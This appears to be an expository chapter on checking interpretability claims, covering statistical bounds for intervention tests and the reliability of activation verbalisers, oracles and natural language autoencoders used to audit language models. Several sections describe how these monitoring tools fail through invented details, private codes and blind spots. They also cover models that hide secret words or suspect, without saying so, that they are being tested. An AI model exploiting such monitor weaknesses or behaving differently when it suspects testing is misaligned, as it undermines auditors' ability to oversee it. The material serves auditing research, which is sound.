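For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. To get within 0.02 of the true score, the evaluator needs

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 40}{2\times 0.02^2}\;\approx\;4{,}612$$

tests. If the account matches in 93% of them, the evaluator can report a true score between 91% and 95%.

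This guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator watches the results come in and stops when they look good, because every look is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. A simple solution is to divide the 5% risk of error, $\delta$, among all possible looks, giving the look after test $n$ a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$. These shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however long the testing goes on. The margin after 4,612 tests then grows from 0.02 to about 0.048, and reducing it to 0.02 takes about 31,100 tests.

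Trying many accounts and reporting the best one creates a similar problem. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide the risk of error by the number of accounts. With 20 accounts and a fixed number of tests, a margin of 0.02 requires 8,356 tests for each account. The tests must also be separate from the data used to fit the alignment map, because the map's errors on those data will be unusually low.

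### Cheaper bounds

The simple bounds are calculated for results that vary as much as possible. Results vary much less when an account matches nearly every time, and Asiaee uses this to reduce the number of tests needed. For each possible value of the true score, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether the next results will be above or below that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The evaluator can therefore rule out any value for which the gambler reaches $20, and can check the results as often as they like.

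In Asiaee's experiments, this reduced the number of tests by a factor of about 10 to 30. For the simplified digit network, at the 10% swap rate, 64 tests were enough to certify a score of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 under the simple bound. Certifying at least 95% took 252 tests instead of 6,888. Scores close to the threshold can still take many tests to certify. For a smaller version of the network, with an estimated score of 91.7%, certifying 90% took 4,725 tests.

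### Looking for failures without distorting the score

An evaluator who has found a few failures will want to test more cases like them, but doing so makes the account look less accurate than it is. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result. If a kind of test comes up five times as often as it would under the declared distribution, each of its results gets a weight of one fifth.

For example, suppose that 10% of the declared tests involve negation, and that the account fails on 40% of those and on 2% of the rest. Its true failure rate is 5.8%. The evaluator runs 1,000 tests, drawing half of them from the declared distribution and using the other half only for negation:

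| | Tests | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With negation | 550 | 220 | 2/11 | 40 |
| Without negation | 450 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 229 | | 58 |

The raw failure rate is 22.9%, but weighting corrects it to 5.8%. The evaluator also has 220 failures with negation to study, whereas 1,000 ordinary tests would have produced about 40. Drawing part of the sample from the declared distribution keeps the weights from becoming very large. If half the sample comes from it, no weight can exceed 2.

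Asiaee concludes that sampling that keeps adjusting to past failures is better for finding failures than for certifying good scores. In one comparison, it needed a median of 3,800 tests to certify a score of at least 90%, while ordinary sampling needed 1,217. It also wasn't clearly faster at proving that a bad account was bad, with a median of 118 tests against 88 for ordinary sampling. An evaluator who wants both a score and a collection of failures could reasonably run two separate tests.

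Asiaee says the method measures a score and can't show that the account captures the network's causal structure. The false account of the adding network with the idle neuron would match in all 4,612 tests, and the evaluator could certify that it scores at least 98%.

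## Checking descriptions of activations written by a language model

So far, a person has had to think of the account that an intervention test checks, but language models can now write such accounts. An *activation verbaliser* is a language model trained to turn another model's activations into text. Suppose we pause a purchasing agent just before it orders from supplier B, copy its activations and give them to a verbaliser. The verbaliser writes, "comparing two prices, leaning towards the cheaper one, suspects this is a test". The agent might really suspect a test, which would be important to know, or the verbaliser might have made that up.

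### Asking questions about activations

An *activation oracle* is a verbaliser that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by giving a copy of the *target model* (the model under study) further training. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholders and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At an early layer, the researchers add the target's activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders:

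$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's activation at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the activation from the target. The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$, so only the direction of $v_i$ carries information.

The researchers train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the target's instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text the target has read. In the rest, the oracle has to give the words just before or after the point where the researchers took the activations.

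The tests were much harder than the training. In one, 20 target models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from models like these. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. An oracle can therefore sometimes find information that the text doesn't contain, though in this test it was usually wrong.

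### Rebuilding the activation from its description

An oracle that is asked a question about an activation can guess the answer from the question itself. *Natural language autoencoders* avoid this by asking no question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the target model together. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it. The other, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and rebuilds the activation as $\hat h$. The verbaliser's reward is higher the closer $\hat h$ is to $h$, so training doesn't require anyone to know what the activations mean.

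The pair needs a sensible starting point. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be "thinking" at the end of each, and they first trained both halves on these guesses. They measure the quality of reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

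where $\bar h$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean over many activations. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The score was about 0.3–0.4 after the first stage and 0.6–0.8 at the end of training.

The descriptions have led to discoveries. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker despite the English message. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

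Researchers can also test a description by editing it and using the edit to change the model's activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, and the model then mostly ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the model was planning its rhyme, but it doesn't support everything else in the description, which also quoted lines of verse that weren't in the prompt.

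Descriptions of activations often include invented claims. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations were right about the text's themes 64% of the time, about the people and things it mentioned 28% of the time, and about details 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring positions in the text.

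### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

If a reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description alone, the description must contain information about the activation, though some of its claims may still be false. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, reports that descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the reward requires descriptions to be true, or even readable.

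*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows how inaccurate descriptions of activations can be. The researchers trained one autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in the usual way. For another, they told Claude to make every statement in its initial guesses false. For a passage about Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages.

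| | Usual start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text, before the reward stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text, at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, although nearly everything it wrote was false. During the reward stage, the ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction score rose from 0.61 to 0.70, while its share of true claims fell by almost two-thirds. At least for this model, a rising reconstruction score did not indicate that the descriptions were becoming more accurate.

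One reason may be that a few true words account for most of the score. Even when told to lie, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained to write only the paragraph about that word still scored 0.67.

Training removes wording that doesn't help reconstruction. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial guess, the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of the reward stage, because it took up space and was the same for every activation. But a false statement that varies with the activation can remain, because the reconstructor can learn which activations it goes with.

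### Flipping one claim at a time

An overall score can't show which parts of a description matter. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, therefore changes one claim at a time, for example replacing the name of a city with another, and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. If $r(z)$ is the score for description $z$, and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same description with claim $c$ flipped, the drop is

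$$\Delta r(c)=r(z)-r(z_{\neg c}).$$

A claim is *grounded* if the drop exceeds a small threshold.

Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims from the autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoder's descriptions scored 0.84 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 2.1% of the claims were grounded (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold).

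The other 98% were not necessarily false, because grounding measures whether the reconstructor uses a claim, and a true claim can go unused. The test also detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time in a control, so Dingeto treats 2% as a lower bound. Still, the score clearly depends more on the general topic than on the facts. Paraphrasing a description lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.75, while hiding its content words lowered it to 0.04.

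Many of the missing facts may not have been in the activation. Dingeto trained probes to read specific facts directly from the activations, and they did only about 6% better than chance, while probes for the general topic did 18% better. When the activation lacks specific facts, a verbaliser that has learned to write detailed paragraphs will fill in details anyway.

This test works only if the edit changes the claim and nothing else. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were.

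### Recognising an activation without getting the facts right

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) distinguishes *identification*, which is matching a description to the right activation among many, from *discrimination*, which is telling a true description of an activation from a false one. Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild an activation. This helps with identification, but the autoencoder is never trained to reject false descriptions.

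The experiment used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to rebuild an activation from the original description and from each of eight alternatives, then checked which rebuilt activation was closer to the real one. The original description gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with copies that had one claim changed, where guessing would give 50%.

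The reconstructor was more sensitive to a description's wording than to whether its claims were true. On average, changing one claim (in one case, only "trademark" to "copyright") moved the rebuilt activation 0.06 degrees further from the real one, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim moved it 1.78 degrees.

The 60.2% is a rough estimate from 35 conversations, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%. Denamganaï also assumes that the original description is true. Since verbalisers invent so many details, both versions may be false in some pairs, and even a perfect judge would then have no reason to prefer the original. This could explain part of the poor result. But auditors have the same difficulty in practice, because they don't know which details the verbaliser invented.

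### Private codes

A claim can also be grounded but false. Because the verbaliser and the reconstructor are trained together, they can develop a *private code*, in which the reconstructor decodes a false phrase as something other than its English meaning.

Dingeto demonstrated this with small networks trained on artificial stories, where the truth is known exactly. Each story mentions a person, a place and an object before the researcher reads the activation, and an activity and something the person finds after it. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The verbaliser produced a description that scored 0.94, in which Mia is at a market with a mirror, and later paints and finds a shell.

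| Word in the description | True? | Drop in score when flipped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | yes | 0.01 | true, but hardly used |
| market | no (forest) | 0.10 | private code |
| mirror | no (compass) | 0.11 | private code |
| paint | no (juggle) | 0.14 | private code |
| shell | no (bead) | 0.00 | false and unused |

The word "paint" had the largest effect, although the activation couldn't contain information about Mia's later activity because the network hadn't read that part of the story yet.

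Private codes appeared in all five runs with ordinary training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto scored the same descriptions with a reconstructor that hadn't trained with the verbaliser. In the coded parts, the share of claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded.

There is less evidence of codes in large autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and this made reconstruction only slightly worse. Denamganaï found that the loss from a typical paraphrase by an outside model was 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description. These checks make a code based on exact wording unlikely. They are weaker evidence against a code like "market", because a paraphrase or a French translation would still mention a market, so an independent reconstructor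 is the better test.

### Training the target model

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims, but this only changed how it arranged its sentences. The approach that worked was to train the target model. During its training, small classifiers read one layer and try to predict chosen facts, such as the place in the story. Their error is added to the model's ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}},$$

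where $w$ sets how much the facts count. The model then learns to keep those facts in a form that a simple classifier can read. Dingeto evaluates the result with newly trained classifiers, in case the original ones and the model have developed a code of their own.

In the artificial stories, this almost completely solved the problem. A new verbaliser correctly described Mia as being in the forest with a compass, and no codes appeared in any run. The change barely worsened the model's ordinary predictions.

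The results for Pythia-160M, a small language model, were more mixed. With this training, 44–46% of the chosen words that the verbaliser mentioned were in the text, up from about 6% without it. A new classifier was much more reliable than the verbaliser. Dingeto also edited descriptions to include a false word that barely lowered the reconstruction score, and the classifier could still tell the true words from the false ones (AUROC 0.95). A similar classifier on the ordinary model scored 0.51, about the same as guessing.

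This protection covers only facts that the developer chose in advance, whereas much of a verbaliser's appeal is that it may mention something nobody expected. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. The method also shows only that the model stores a fact. In Dingeto's tests, changing the activation hardly affected the model's behaviour, so the model may not have been using the stored facts.

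### What a reader of the text could have guessed

A description can be true and still reveal nothing about the model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They took six kinds of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, from earlier evaluations of verbalisers. They then compared a trained verbaliser, of the kind that activation oracles build on, with the same language model given only the original text and the question.

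| Target model | Verbaliser with activations | Same model with only the text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 68% |

The activations gave no overall advantage, so a good score on these questions is weak evidence that a verbaliser can read a model's internal state. The researchers also trained a model to recover the original text from the activations, and answering from the recovered text worked about as well as the verbaliser for most kinds of question. A verbaliser might therefore be inferring the text's content and then answering from its own general knowledge.

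To test this, the researchers created cases in which the verbaliser knew facts that the target model didn't. The verbaliser often presented its own knowledge as the target's. This could badly mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether a model had learned something dangerous.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on the tests they used to track their autoencoders during training. Anyone who had read the purchasing agent's conversation could easily guess "comparing two prices". The description "suspects this is a test" is more interesting because the agent never wrote it.

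### Information that isn't in the text

There is good evidence that verbalisers can sometimes report information that isn't in the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had learned to hide a secret word. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version on the same prompt, and gave the difference to the original model's verbaliser. It named the secret word for most of these models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so the word can't have come from the conversation. The method was worse than the best specialised methods at detecting models with harmful training.

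The model's suspicion of being tested is harder to check because nobody knows what it actually suspects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should affect this suspicion. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response if any of its descriptions mentioned a test. They counted more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 evaluations the model never mentioned a test in writing. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, they counted two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

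A person might separate tests from ordinary use in the same way, since many test prompts look artificial. The researchers therefore also kept the prompts unchanged and pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. Mentions of a test became more common when they pushed towards it and less common when they pushed away. This supports reading the descriptions as evidence of something in the activations. But the percentages depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 points, so they can't be read as the model's estimate of the probability that it is being tested.

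### Blind spots and false confidence

It seems natural to train a specialised oracle for each model one wants to audit. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make the oracle worse at finding the very thing the model is hiding. Their target models, versions of Qwen3-8B, each kept one of five secret words. The clearest results came from models trained only to give hints:

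| Activations the oracle was trained on | Secret word recovered |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

A probe could still read the word inside the specialised oracle, but the oracle didn't write it. The oracle probably learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training and never helped to answer a question. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret, but specialised oracles still had no reliable advantage. An auditor should therefore include an oracle trained on the original model, and should not treat an oracle's failure to report something as evidence that it is absent.

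An oracle's wrong answers also sound as fluent as its right ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to measure confidence on the secret-word task, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each combination. Confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. In one pair of answers about a model hiding the word "blue", the oracle reported 100% confidence in both the right answer and a wrong one. Sampling 20 answers and counting how many agreed gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

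When the auditor has a list of possible answers, the best method is to have the oracle score each one directly, which more than doubled accuracy in some cases. If there is no list, agreement among 20 answers gave the best-calibrated confidence, and five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the method. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has neither a list nor labelled examples of that goal, so these results may not apply.

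### Models trained to explain themselves

A model's ordinary explanations of its own behaviour predict that behaviour slightly better than other models' explanations do. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether descriptions of a model's internals show a similar advantage. They trained several models, including a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, to explain Llama-3.1-8B, using existing interpretability methods to supply the answers.

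The main task was to describe *features*, which are directions in a network's activations that tend to respond to some kind of input, such as city names. The first column of results below shows how closely the descriptions matched existing labels, as scored by a language model. The second column is for whole activations, which the explainers hadn't seen in training, and shows how well another model could use the descriptions to predict where similar activations would occur. Both scores are out of 100.

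| Explainer | Match with feature labels | Prediction for whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (a close relative) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after learning to translate activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target did much better than Qwen3-8B and even a far larger Llama model. Li, Guo and colleagues interpret this as *privileged access*, meaning that a model can explain its own computation more accurately than other models can. They found the same pattern when explainers had to predict how swapping an activation or deleting part of the input would change the target's output.

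But Llama-3-8B, a different model, did as well on features as the target. The larger Llama model also improved greatly when the researchers first taught it to convert the target's activations into ones like its own. A simpler explanation is that a model can more easily read activations in a format it already uses. That is a practical reason to start from a copy of the target, but it isn't evidence that a model has access to its own reasons that no outsider could have. The copy was also trained while the target stayed fixed, so the model that wrote the explanations was no longer quite the model they described.

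The tasks about swapped activations and deleted inputs are especially useful for auditing because an evaluator can check the explainer's predictions directly. If the explainer predicts that removing a hint would change the model's answer from C to A, the evaluator can remove the hint and see whether the answer changes to A.

### Testing a description claim by claim

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, recommends treating a verbaliser's output as a candidate explanation until an intervention confirms it. For the purchasing agent, this could work as follows:

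1. *Split the description into claims and define each one.* "Suspects this is a test" could mean that the agent would behave differently if the situation looked more like ordinary business. "Leaning towards the cheaper one" could mean that it would order from A if A were cheaper.
2. *Give the same text to a reader without the activations.* Ask it what the agent is probably thinking. If it also writes "comparing two prices", that claim may be true, but the verbaliser has added no evidence about the agent's internals.
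3. *Look for agreement.* Sample several descriptions, take activations from neighbouring positions, and use a second verbaliser with different training. If only one description in 20 mentions a test, it's a weak lead. Ignore any confidence that the verbaliser states in words.
4. *Flip each remaining claim and rebuild the activation.* Use a reconstructor that didn't train with the verbaliser. A clear drop shows that the claim carries information about the activation, while the absence of one leaves the question open.
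5. *Intervene on the agent.* Replace "suspects this is a test" with "believes this is a real order", add the resulting difference to the activations, and see whether the order changes. Compare this with a random change of the same size.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something close to the last step with a model that was told to name an odd number, but whose instructions also revealed that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually named an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and added the resulting difference to the model's activations at a single position. The model then named odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer, so it can't simply have put the new answer into the model.

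An evaluator can't always run every step, because activation oracles have no reconstructor and a company may not let outsiders change its model's activations. The evaluator can still change the situation, for instance by raising supplier B's price or making the order look more realistic, and see whether the agent behaves as the description implies.
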